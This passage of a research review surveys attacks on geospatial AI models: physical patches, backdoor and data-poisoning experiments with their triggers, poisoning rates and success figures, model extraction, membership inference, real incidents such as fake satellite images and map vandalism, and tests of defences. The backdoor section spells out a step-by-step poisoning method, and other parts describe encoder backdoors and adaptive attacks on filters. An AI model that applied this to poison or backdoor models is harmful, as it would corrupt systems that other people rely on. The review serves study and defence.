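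A printed pattern may fail to fool a model even when it is a few dozen pixels wide in the image. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, a decal two metres wide fooled a segmentation model in 69% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% of those from 50 to 63 metres. The camera's focal length implies that the decal was still more than 20 pixels wide at the greater height. Each rate comes from fewer than 70 views of three vehicles, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline is steep.

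A patch eight pixels wide would measure 2.4 metres at a ground sample distance of 30 centimetres, which is wider than a car, and 24 metres at a ground sample distance of 3 metres. The car trials therefore provide a good deal of evidence about drones and low-flying aircraft, but very little about hiding cars from satellites.

A pattern around a 40-metre airliner would be at least 133 pixels wide in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, and at least 13 pixels wide in images with 3-metre pixels. The tests on model aircraft are therefore more relevant to satellites than those on real cars. But a tabletop test leaves out the haze between the ground and orbit, and an attacker would have to cover a large part of an airfield with a bright pattern that any analyst could see.

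### What a trial takes

Du and colleagues write that they did not test every combination of conditions because the experiment required approval from the civil aviation authorities and enough people to run it, and because they could not control the weather or the light. They also did not test the strips in the car park, because the cars there were parked too close together.

The desert team needed a property, a Jeep and a hired drone photographer, and glare, dust and trees obscured part of the view. By contrast, training each detector took one to eight hours on a graphics processor.

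Model cars avoid most of the expense but bring other problems. Shrestha and colleagues incorrectly assembled the frame of markers for measuring the camera's position, so they had to work out the distance from the known length of each car. They had also hoped to test a segmentation model, but it outlined the unaltered cars well enough in only 5 of 24 photographs.

A satellite trial would need a much larger pattern, a suitable site and a clear sky when the satellite passed. The pattern would also have to last. Xu and colleagues note that the 2018 study by Czaja and colleagues named viewing angle and changes in the scene over time as two main obstacles to physical attacks. The trials with cars and aircraft tested viewing angle to some extent, but none left a pattern outside for a season to see whether it still worked.

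## Experiments on training data and on model secrecy

A patch on a roof has to fool a model trained on unaltered data. An attacker who can alter the training data can instead train the mistake into the model beforehand, and later needs only a simple signal to trigger it.

### How a backdoor works

Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, provide a simple example. They used EuroSAT, a public collection of about 27,000 Sentinel-2 images in ten classes, such as "highway", "pasture" and "river". Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and has 13 bands. The attack has four steps:

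1. The attacker chooses a trigger (a white square in the bottom right corner) and a target label ("river").
2. They add the square to 10% of the training images in each class and relabel those images "river".
3. They train the model on the clean and altered images together. A highway with a square now counts as a river and a highway without one is still a highway, so the model can get both right only by learning what the square means.
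4. Later, they add the square to any image that they want the model to misread.

In each band, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where x is the original image, Δ contains the square's pixel values, and m is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else.

A model without the backdoor classified 93% of clean images correctly, and the backdoored models classified 91% to 93% correctly, depending on the size of the square that triggered the backdoor. When the square was present, the backdoored models labeled essentially every image "river", even if the square was only two pixels wide. An owner who tested 1,000 clean images would see about 70 errors from a model without the backdoor and 70 to 90 from a backdoored one, a difference unlikely to raise suspicion.

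The attacker in this experiment is a contractor who trains the model for a client, such as a local government with little computing power. The contractor holds all the training data, so nobody else checks the labels. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can add only a few images to a public dataset.

Islam and colleagues also put the square in only some of the bands, and the attack still worked at least 99% of the time. One version left red, green and blue unchanged, so a person viewing the image in ordinary colour would not see the square. But such a trigger would be hard to build on the ground. Every version of the attack used at least one of the three Sentinel-2 bands with 60-metre pixels, and a two-pixel square is only 20 metres wide. One of those bands, the cirrus band, records almost nothing from the ground because water vapour absorbs light at that wavelength.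 The attacker would therefore have to edit the image file.

### Why success rates vary so much

The first backdoor study on satellite images had less uniform results. Brewer, Lin and Runfola, of William & Mary, used a white square 25 pixels wide on the UCM dataset and a set of road images from Virginia. Brewer (2022), in *Deep Learning from Space*, reports that success ranged from 0 to 100%, depending strongly on which classes the attacker targeted. The high success rate that Islam and colleagues cite from this study describes only the top of that range. Features common in satellite images also affected the results, possibly because a white square can look like a roof seen from above.

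Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, wanted a trigger that people would not notice. Theirs is a composite of ten images, made in the same way as in the Mixup-Attack. A wavelet transform splits each picture into a coarse layer, which contains the broad areas of light and dark, and layers of fine detail. The attack mixes only the coarse layers:

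new coarse layer = 0.6 × image's coarse layer + 0.4 × trigger's coarse layer

It then puts the image's own detail back, so the scene looks much the same but with slightly different colouring.

The researchers poisoned 30% of the training images and changed each one's label to the next class on the list. An attack counted as a success if the model gave any wrong label. The network ResNet18 misclassified 73% of the images containing the trigger from UCM and 96% of those from AID, a larger collection of aerial and satellite images. Its accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points on each dataset.

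When Dräger and colleagues tried Brewer's white square on the same network, it succeeded on 94% of the AID images but only 45% of the UCM ones. The square had worked every time on EuroSAT, but this task was probably harder. The EuroSAT model had to learn only that a square means "river", whereas this one had to recognise the scene, detect the square and output the next class on the list. The UCM training set also gave it little to learn from, with only 1,050 images in 21 classes and about 15 poisoned examples per class.

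Counting every wrong answer as a success can make a failed attack look partly effective. In one segmentation test, the white square trigger was counted as successful on 15.5% of pixels. But the same model without a backdoor had a mean F-score of 83, so it would have mislabelled many of those pixels anyway. The wavelet trigger caused errors on 85% of pixels in that test, which ordinary mistakes cannot explain.

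The wavelet step barely raises the success rate. Blending the whole trigger image into the photograph worked on 71% of UCM images, compared with 73% for the wavelet version, but left the picture visibly blurrier. Both triggers cover the whole image, so the attacker must be able to edit the file when the model is in use. Somebody with that access could often use an ordinary perturbation without poisoning the training data, although the backdoor has the advantage of needing no gradients and no copy of the model.

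Poisoning more images usually makes the trigger more reliable, but it also makes the model less accurate on clean images. With a much fainter trigger, raising the poisoned share from 10% to 40% lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean UCM images from about 92% to about 63%, which a developer would be unlikely to accept.

### Poisoning without false labels

False labels are also easy to find. If 30% of the labels are wrong, someone who checks ten random images has a 97% chance of seeing at least one wrong label. If 10% are wrong, the chance is 65%. An outsider would therefore prefer to leave the labels correct.

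Lanier and colleagues tried to hide buildings from a model by poisoning its training data, which were satellite images of Shanghai from the public SpaceNet collection. They tested two kinds of patch and poisoned four different shares of the images, from 1% to 30%. Their best attack reduced accuracy on the patched test images by 11% of its normal value. None of the other seven combinations reduced it by more than 4%, and one slightly increased it. The best result came from poisoning only 1% of the images. It may have been luck, because if the model had been learning to respond to the patch, poisoning more images would probably have worked better.

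They suggest three reasons for the failure. The model may not have been accurate enough, the patch may have varied too much between images, or the model may have ignored the patch because it appeared only on land without buildings. The last explanation seems the most convincing, because a model can recognise empty land without a patch, so learning to associate the two would not improve its predictions.

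An experiment at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory supports this explanation. Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, replaced the buildings in 10% of their training images with a picture of foliage but kept the label "building". They compare the result to a roof garden. The trained models then labelled about 90% of the pixels in pasted patches of that foliage as "building". The real buildings were gone from the altered images, so the models could learn the label there only from the foliage.

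This attack makes a model detect buildings where there are none. The state that wants to hide its secret hall could presumably try the reverse, by pasting a distinctive roof over trees in the training images and leaving the label as "foliage".

Bishoff and colleagues also tried a black line and a black square as triggers, this time with false labels. These triggers made the models label 92% to 94% of foliage pixels as "building", with little difference between models that used colour, near-infrared or both. Extra bands had protected the cloud detector from paint, but they do not protect a model when an attacker can edit every band of a file.

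The effect of this poisoning on normal performance is unclear. On clean images, the models poisoned with the line or square scored about 0.84 on a standard measure of overlap, compared with 0.76 for the unpoisoned models. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the models that much, so the two scores were probably measured on different images.

| Study | Images poisoned | Labels | Result with the trigger present |
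|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | 10% | False | 99–100% of images labelled "river" |
| Dräger and colleagues, scene classification with ResNet18 | 30% | False | 73% (UCM) and 96% (AID) of images labelled wrongly |
| Bishoff and colleagues, line or square | 10% | False | 92–94% of foliage pixels labelled "building" |
| Bishoff and colleagues, pasted foliage | 10% | Correct | About 90% of pasted pixels labelled "building" |
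| Lanier and colleagues | 1–30% | Correct | Accuracy fell by at most 11% |

More recent work from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, raises doubts about whether attackers could poison enough data in practice. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) used visible patches to poison detectors of military vehicles. They chose patches because an enemy could fix one to a tank, whereas adding digital noise would mean breaking into well-guarded military systems. The attack could succeed, but only after they had poisoned a substantial part of the training data.

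### How exposed is the training data?

Geospatial developers often use labels made by other people, such as those in OpenStreetMap. A dishonest map editor can change the labels but not the images, and so needs a trigger that is already in the images. They might delete the outline of every blue-roofed building in a city, hoping that models will learn to ignore blue roofs. None of the experiments above tested this kind of attack. Map vandalism happens, but this attack would require many edits, and their pattern could expose it.

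Brewer's road data show how much a dataset can depend on a few contributors. Up to thirty people drove 2,400 kilometres of Virginia's roads with a phone app that measured vibration, and each driver's judgement helped set the boundaries between high, middle and low quality. Only 712 of the 53,686 images showed low-quality roads. One dishonest driver could have supplied a large part of that class, so poisoning 10% of a rare class may be much easier than poisoning 10% of the whole dataset.

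Bishoff and colleagues consider poisoning one of the more practical attacks because researchers commonly download datasets from unregulated sources. Datasets that someone has cropped, labelled and re-uploaded are easier to tamper with than the original satellite images. Researchers also reuse the same few datasets. UCM, for example, appears in GeoThreat and in the studies led by Brewer and Dräger. A poisoned copy of a popular dataset could spread widely, but more people would also have a clean copy to compare it with.

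Armed forces are also vulnerable. Liezenga and colleagues report that military developers are adopting open datasets and pretrained models because building a system without them is very slow and sometimes impossible.

A backdoor in a popular pretrained model could reach everyone who adapts it, and research on general vision models suggests that this danger is realistic. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), an attacker can corrupt an encoder's internal features so that the model represents all images containing the trigger similarly. The backdoor can then survive fine-tuning for a new task, often without reducing accuracy on clean images. *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026) describes a backdoor that becomes active only when a developer fine-tunes the encoder, so testing the encoder right after downloading it would presumably not reveal the backdoor.

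It is uncertain how well these findings apply to geo-foundation models, which developers often adapt to new sensors and extra bands. Bai and colleagues attacked models built from public weights, but nobody had tampered with those weights, so their results do not settle the question. As recently as January 2025, *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* described itself as the first systematic study of the risks of using pretrained models in the field.

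### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction and data inference, two of He's four scenarios, target a model's secrets.

An attacker extracts a model by sending it images, recording its outputs and training a copy on the resulting pairs. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) notes that researchers commonly measure the efficiency of such attacks by the number of queries. An attacker who has images like those in the training data can use them as queries. Without such images, an attacker can generate artificial queries and refine them using the model's outputs, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

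The evidence that extraction works comes from other fields, such as recommendation systems and self-driving cars, but there are two reasons to expect it would also work on geospatial models. First, Sentinel-2 images of most of the world's land are free, so an attacker would rarely need artificial queries. Second, a segmentation model reveals more per query than a classifier does. It returns 65,536 labels for a patch of 256 by 256 pixels, where a classifier returns one, although many of those labels are redundant because neighbouring pixels usually have the same label.

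In the test by Zhang and colleagues, even a perfect copy could have improved the attacker's results in fooling the original by only ten percentage points. A copy might help more against a model for an unusual sensor, but outsiders often cannot query such models. A company that sells access to its model may be harmed more by the copying itself than by attacks that use the copy.

### Was this image in the training data?

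Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a model was trained on a particular record. It exploits models' tendency to be more confident about records in their training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, demonstrated it on models trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. They used shadow models, stand-ins whose training data they controlled, to learn how a model's outputs differ between records that were in its training data and records that were not.

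Ten years later, Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, tested such attacks on UCM and AID. They trained 32 networks on different random parts of each dataset, then attacked each one using the other 31 as shadow models. They measured success as the probability that an attack ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5. The strongest attack scored 0.785 on UCM and 0.689 on AID.

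An attacker who wants to avoid false alarms can set a strict threshold. When the attack wrongly flagged only 0.1% of outside images, it found 8.7% of the UCM training images. How far the attacker can trust a flag depends on how common training images are among the candidates. If they are half of the candidates, a flag is correct with probability

(0.5 × 0.087) / (0.5 × 0.087 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 99%

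If only one candidate in 1,000 is a training image, the probability is

(0.001 × 0.087) / (0.001 × 0.087 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 8%

A state that wants to know which of its thousands of buildings the inspectors have studied is probably closer to the second case. The figures are also rough, because the UCM experiment used only 1,470 images, so 0.1% is only one or two images.

This experiment favored the attacker, who could train shadow models of the same design on images from the same collection and already had the exact image being tested. A real state would have its own photographs of a missile base, but probably not the inspectors' photograph, which might have been taken on a different date by a different sensor. The experiment tested whether a particular image was in the training data, which is easier than testing whether any image of a particular place was.

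Duong and colleagues also tried federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their images. On UCM, this lowered the attack's score to 0.63–0.70, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 97% to 87–94%. The lower accuracy does not fully explain the improved privacy, because the two most accurate federated methods leaked less than the least accurate one.

Mapping models may leak more than these classifiers. Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that segmentation models can be considerably more vulnerable under some threat models, though their work was not specific to remote sensing. It is less clear how vulnerable geo-foundation models are. Developers train many of them by hiding parts of an image and making the model fill them in, and *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image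 Modeling* (2024) argues that most earlier attacks do not readily apply to models trained this way.

### From images to places

An attacker may find it easier to learn which region a model was trained on. Lanier and colleagues trained three building classifiers, one each on Rio de Janeiro, Shanghai and Las Vegas. Their attacker had the models' parameters and labelled test images from all three cities, ran each model on each set of images, and guessed that a model was trained on the city where its loss was lowest. The guesses were right for all three models, which had a 1 in 27 chance of happening by random guessing.

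The attack does not need the original training images, because a model tends to work best on the kind of city it was trained on. Las Vegas and Shanghai differ greatly in roof colour and the amount of greenery. Identifying one city among the hundreds used to train a global model would probably be harder. Even a correct answer reveals only the city, not which site within it interested the developers.

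Recovering a secret address or an unknown military site is a more ambitious goal, and the argument that it is possible rests mainly on research into language models. Rao and colleagues cite studies in which carefully chosen prompts made these models repeat memorised text. They add that someone who stole a geospatial model's weights might reconstruct training data from them. Leaked "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers tuned on users' inputs, might reveal places that users often mention. These warnings are reasonable, but the paper contains no experiments.

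*Segmentations-Leak* (2019) lists locations among the kinds of data on which membership inference had already succeeded. But membership inference can only confirm that a record the attacker already has was in the training data, so it cannot reveal an unknown address.

The danger also depends on what a model can output. Unlike a classifier that outputs only labels such as "river" or "highway", a vision-language model can reproduce an address from its training data. Researchers could measure the risk without exposing anyone by adding invented addresses to such a model's training data and then trying to extract them with prompts.

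## Incidents outside the laboratory

The attackers in the experiments described so far were researchers who wanted people to know what they had done. Outside the laboratory, people have tried to deceive newspaper readers, map users and probably missiles, for reasons ranging from propaganda to art. These incidents show which deceptions people choose to attempt, but hardly anyone has measured their effect on a trained model.

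Most incidents outside the laboratory weren't aimed at a geospatial AI model. A forged satellite image can fool a person, and misleading phone data can fool a conventional system, which follows rules that programmers wrote. The table sorts the main cases by target.

| Event | Target | Did anyone publish a measured effect on a trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake scenes made in Google Earth, 2026 | People | No |
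| Fake satellite images of the Iran war, 2026 | People | No |
| Antisemitic name for New York, 2018 | People who use maps | In part: screening software held the edit, but a person released it |
| Invented beaches, 2024 | The map inside a game | No |
| False traffic jam in Berlin, 2020 | Google Maps' traffic software | No, though the street turned red on the map |
| Tyres and painted aircraft at Russian bases, from 2023 | Probably missile seekers, which may or may not use trained models | No |
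| Strike on a school in Minab, 2026 | None: nobody alleges a deception | No |

### An image generator in Google Earth

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, its browsable globe of satellite and aerial images. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) invited users to zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there, such as Pompeii before the eruption or a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo. According to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, the software captured the current map view and used it as the base for the new image.

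Henk van Ess, who investigates events using public sources, asked Google's AI tool for satellite images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. He told NPR that none of his requests were refused (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR's staff generated images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda showed a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one and asked readers which was which.

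Google withdrew the feature on 31 July. It said that professionals had found good uses for it, but that people were also sharing screenshots of generated images that seemed to break its rules, and that it would work on stronger guardrails. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google planned to bring the feature back. A week later, Hong asked whether the feature would return, and Google did not immediately answer (*Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, 2026).

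Google also defended the design, saying that the generated images never appeared in the main Google Earth for other users and that all of them carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect. It said anyone in doubt could check an image with its Gemini app or image search. Korda replied that a casual viewer would not check, and that researchers had quickly disproved Google's claim that checking would settle whether an image was generated.

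Van Ess had a different worry, telling NPR that fakes would now come from inside the tool people use to check pictures. Investigators use Google Earth as a dated record of what a place looked like. This criticism is partly unfair, because the false scenes never entered the base imagery, according to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*. The danger lay in screenshots that looked as if they came from the base imagery.

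The most durable objection is that fakes give people an excuse to reject real images. Van Ess, whom Hong quotes, imagines an official dismissing a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI. This requires only that the public know the tool exists, so withdrawing the feature does not take away the excuse. The official also had this excuse before the feature was released, because people had been making fake satellite images from Google Earth pictures for months. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that the feature "just" streamlined the process, which Godin expected to make fakes more common.

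There is little evidence of harm. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quotes a popular X account's claim of "immediate, catastrophic damage" to the credibility of satellite imagery, but nobody has measured any. Hong writes that users began making images meant for disinformation, but the two examples in that passage, a nuclear plant in Iran and refugees near the Mexican border, match scenes that van Ess had made as a test. The feature lasted about a day, and most of the fakes that reporters described came from people who wanted to show how dangerous it was.

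Adversarial examples fool only the model, whereas a good forgery of this kind fools people and would probably fool a detector too, because the detector has no other information about the place. None of the critics seems to have tested such a forgery on a detector.

### Forged images of the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and fake satellite images soon followed. The Tehran Times, a newspaper close to the Iranian state, posted two pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar, before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the "before" picture was a genuine Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain from February 2025. An AI tool had made the "after" picture from it. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that a row of cars parked in the same positions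 in both pictures helped expose the fake.

DW counted more than 950,000 views of the newspaper's post, while Chopra reports millions of views as the image spread in several languages. Both figures may be right, since the second seems to include copies. Iran had in fact attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine images from the satellite companies Planet Labs and Airbus show the damage. People who believed the fake were right that Iran had hit an American base, but wrong about the country and what the strike had destroyed.

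Some fakes involved false identities too. An X account posing as MizarVision, a real company in Shanghai, posted a picture of a burning refinery in Qatar in which all the explosions had reached nearly the same stage. Someone had evidently copied one plume of smoke several times. MizarVision had warned in February that every X account using its name was an impostor.

That warning casts doubt on another report. According to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, MizarVision itself posted on X a colour picture of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base. The satellite company Vantor recognised the picture as its own, but the satellite that took it records only in black and white. The account that posted it probably belonged to an impostor, either the same one or another. The burning ship was presumably real, since Vantor complained only about the added colour.

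It is hard to say how common such fakes are. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* cites a New York Times count of more than 110 AI-made fakes in two weeks, but that figure covers all kinds of videos and pictures. Frank Backes, who runs a space industry group for sharing security information, told SpaceNews that falsified satellite images were still far from the norm. Such images are not new either; DW reports that Russia faked some after a Malaysian airliner came down in 2014.

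The best way to check a suspicious image is often to compare it with a genuine one. After a militant attack in Niger in January, pictures appeared of an airport on fire. Vantor compared them with its own photograph from the same day, which revealed that they were fake and showed the wrong airport. During the Iran war, however, many suppliers limited public access to sharp images so that nobody could use them for targeting. This was a reasonable way to protect people on the ground, but it left the public with fewer genuine images to compare with the fakes.

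Fact-checkers can list only the fakes they catch, and these contain clumsy mistakes such as a visible Gemini watermark, cloned smoke or meaningless coordinates. The known cases therefore probably make forgers look less skilful than they are. These fakes also spread through social media, whereas a monitoring agency normally gets its images directly from a supplier, with records of who handled them. A model that used images from social media would be much more exposed to fakes, but none of the fact-checks mentions a fake misleading a geospatial model.

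### False data in maps

On 10 August 2018, an OpenStreetMap user gave New York and several of its landmarks antisemitic and neo-Nazi names. Other volunteers quickly reversed the edits and blocked the user, but the edits had already reached Mapbox, which supplies apps with maps built from OpenStreetMap and other sources. The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) reports that Mapbox's screening process flagged the edits on 16 August, but that a human editor then approved the new name for New York by mistake.

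On 30 August, the slur appeared in apps including Snapchat, Foursquare and Citi Bike. Time found that OpenStreetMap's own map did not show it. Mapbox says in *Zero tolerance for hate speech* (Gundersen) that the slur was live for four hours and that the company fixed it 57 minutes after a customer complained.

Mapbox blamed a human failure and said its AI had worked. This is mostly fair, because the vandal tried to make more than 80 changes (Villarreal, 2018, *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name*) and the software quarantined all of them. But the software marked the new name as important only because New York is a major label. It did not treat the word "Jew" as a further risk, because the word appears in many legitimate names. The reviewer therefore received a weaker warning than "our AI immediately flagged this malicious edit" suggests.

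Each day, Mapbox reviewed about 70,000 changes and blocked around 50 incidents of vandalism, or roughly one for every 1,400 changes. A reviewer who approves that many harmless changes will occasionally approve a bad one. This vandal wasn't trying to be subtle. Someone who moved the outline of a single building would probably be more likely to get past both the software and the reviewer, and users would take much longer to complain.

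The delay matters for data poisoning because volunteers' corrections protect a model only if they reach its developer in time. Here the volunteers acted quickly, but the false name still reached the public 20 days after the vandal typed it. Similarly, a developer who downloads the map before an error is corrected keeps that error until the next download.

Large users have reason to check each change before they accept it. Facebook's *MaRS* describes a system that does this for Facebook's copy of OpenStreetMap, using fixed rules and machine learning, when the original receives up to five million changes a day. OpenStreetMap has also limited how fast people can edit, after the vandalism and spam that *What happens when VGI is threatened?* analyses. (VGI is volunteered geographic information.)

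Players of the game Pokémon Go came closer to deliberate data poisoning in 2024. One of the game's creatures, Wiglett, appears only at beaches. 404 Media reported that two OpenStreetMap users in Italy had started marking beaches where none existed. One repeat offender added dozens, including some at schools and car parks, and drew a ball from the game on the map.

These players falsified public data to change what a program would do, as a poisoner of training data would. It is not known whether this worked. Slashdot's *Pokemon Go Players Are Vandalizing Real Maps With Fake Data* quotes 404 Media as saying that it was unclear how often the game took in new OpenStreetMap data. Even if the beaches appeared in the game, a simple rule may have put them there, with no trained model involved.

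### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart carrying 99 smartphones through Berlin. Google Maps estimates traffic from the position and speed of its users' phones, so it registered the phones as a line of slow cars and changed the street from green to red on its map.

Weckert's trick of faking a traffic jam with a cart of 99 phones had limits, which he described in an interview reported in Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). Each phone had its own SIM card and was using Google Maps to navigate. The cart had to keep moving, because Maps did not register it when it stopped. The jam also disappeared if a single vehicle drove past at normal speed, so the trick worked only on an empty street.

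Android Authority first warned that Weckert's traffic jam might be a hoax, but it now looks genuine. A Google Maps engineer said publicly that it was possible, and Google joked about "car or cart or camel" without disputing it. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that Weckert insisted the jam was real and that other people had since repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

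The effect on traffic is less certain. The Japan Media Arts Festival's award description, *Google Maps Hacks*, says the work sent cars along other routes. That is likely if anyone nearby was following the app, but neither Weckert nor Google seems to have published a count of diverted cars.

Google did not explain whether fixed rules or a trained model turned the street red, but the distinction hardly matters here. All 99 phones really were moving slowly along that street, so the data they sent was true, and encrypting their messages would not have helped. The software wrongly assumed that each phone was in a car. An attacker who understands such an assumption can exploit it without using gradients.

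### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian drones had often attacked. Ukraine was also acquiring missiles that find their target by comparing an infrared view of it with stored images. The War Zone, a defence news site, wrote at the time that the tyres were most likely meant to confuse these missiles by breaking up the aircraft's outline, but did not rule out other purposes.

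A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents this statement as confirmation of Russia's purpose.

Moore's quoted words make a weaker claim. They describe what tyres do to models but do not explain how Moore knew what Russia intended. Moore named no model and gave no error rate. It is also unclear whether the missiles use trained models. A seeker that matches shapes against a stored library may follow fixed rules, in which case the tyres, like the handcart, would be a trick on a conventional system.

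It is still plausible that the tyres work. In computer tests by Du and colleagues, even patches of random colours lowered a detector's scores for cars. Tyres could have a similar effect by covering part of the aircraft and changing its apparent shape. They are cheap, and using them requires no knowledge of the enemy's software.

Researchers could measure part of the effect without secret information. Commercial satellites have photographed the bombers with tyres on top of them, and older images should show the same types of aircraft without the tyres. Running a public aircraft detector on both sets would show whether tyres disrupt the analysis of satellite images. It would not show whether they disrupt the targeting of a missile, which uses infrared images taken from much closer.

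Moore was mainly interested in how quickly the two sides could adapt. Users could label pictures of the altered aircraft and retrain the model, but if that took six months, the Russians could switch from tyres to something else the next day. Moore therefore wanted users to be able to label new images and start the retraining themselves.

Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, and the outline of a submarine at a naval base. According to The War Zone, these too are most likely decoys for missile seekers. A flat outline casts no shadow, so it should be less convincing to an analyst with a sharp image. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that even an inflatable F-35 would not be enough, because a good decoy has to imitate an aircraft's signature and pattern of activity.

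No published measurement shows that the painted bombers drew a missile or misled a model. An AI-generated picture that spread in March 2026 fooled people and might have looked like such evidence from another war. It showed a bomb crater in the painted outline of an Iranian aircraft. Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, reports that the image carried Google's SynthID watermark and that the aircraft were far too large for the buildings around them.

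### The school in Minab

Grave errors also happen without an adversarial attack. During the Iran war, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

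Nobody alleges that an attacker deceived the system, so Minab is not evidence of an adversarial attack. Counting such failures as attacks would exaggerate the threat. An old image and a forged one can lead to the same wrong target, so the error alone is not enough to tell which was to blame. Some precautions help in both cases, such as checking an image's age and following up warnings.

### No confirmed attack with an optimised pattern

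As of early December 2026, no publicly confirmed case is known of anyone using an optimised adversarial example against a working geospatial AI model. The tyres are the closest case, but nothing suggests that anyone optimised their arrangement against a model. The AI Incident Database, a public list of harms from AI, includes the Tehran Times fake as *Incident 1494*, but in that case AI helped to fool people and was not itself attacked.

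How much this silence tells us depends on how often a successful attack would become public. Suppose the chance is 2% for each attack, and attackers have succeeded 20 times. The probability that none of these attacks has become public is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Somebody who at first thought "no attacks" and "20 attacks" equally likely should then put the chance of no attacks at

1 / (1 + 0.67) ≈ 60%

The lack of public reports would have shifted them by only ten percentage points. If each attack instead had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of the 20 would be about one in a million, so the lack of reports would be very strong evidence that the attacks had not happened. Both rates are invented, and nobody knows the real one, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

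Anyone who opened the app could see the slur over New York, but an attack that hides an object leaves only an empty spot on the map, which gives nobody a reason to look closer. If an analyst later finds the missing object, the obvious explanation is a model error, since these are common. To prove an attack, an investigator would need the exact image the model received, the model's output, and evidence that somebody designed the change. An operator who kept only the finished map could not provide the image.

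Victims may also keep quiet. An army that admitted its detector had missed a launcher would tell the enemy that the trick had worked, and a company that admitted a failure might lose customers. Mapbox did publish an account of its failure, but its customers' users had already seen the slur. Attackers have even less reason to talk. A state that had hidden a missile base would want to keep it hidden. Weckert was an exception because he used the handcart to make a film.

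The lack of reported optimised attacks is still weak evidence that they are rare, because it fits the view of Zhang and colleagues that attackers usually have easier options. The people in these cases did choose simpler methods. The forgers edited pictures, the vandal typed a false name, and the Russians used tyres and paint. Optimised attacks on geospatial models are therefore probably rare so far, but this conclusion rests mostly on the attackers' easier options and only a little on the lack of reports.

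## Tests of defences

Researchers have no confirmed attack to study, so they test defences by attacking their own models. The results depend heavily on what the test attacker knows about the defence.

### Attackers who know the defence

Suppose an agency puts a filter in front of its ship detector to remove small perturbations. A researcher could design an attack that hides ships from the detector alone, run the altered images through the filter, and count the ships the detector finds again. This tests the filter only against attackers who don't know about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the filter and targets it and the detector together.

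Projected gradient descent then needs a gradient for the whole chain, but some filters contain steps, such as rounding, that have no useful gradient. The attacker can replace such a step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the filter adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradients over many draws of the noise, as Expectation Over Transformation averages them over viewing conditions.

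A defence can also look strong because of gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients less useful to an attack without removing the model's mistakes. One warning sign is a black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box one. Another is an attack success rate that jumps when the tester uses more steps or a different search method.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on images that someone has already attacked. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two players:

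min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the images the attacker has found. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of training images with projected gradient descent before training the model on it. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Because the defence is built into the parameters, an ordinary white-box attack on the finished model is already adaptive.

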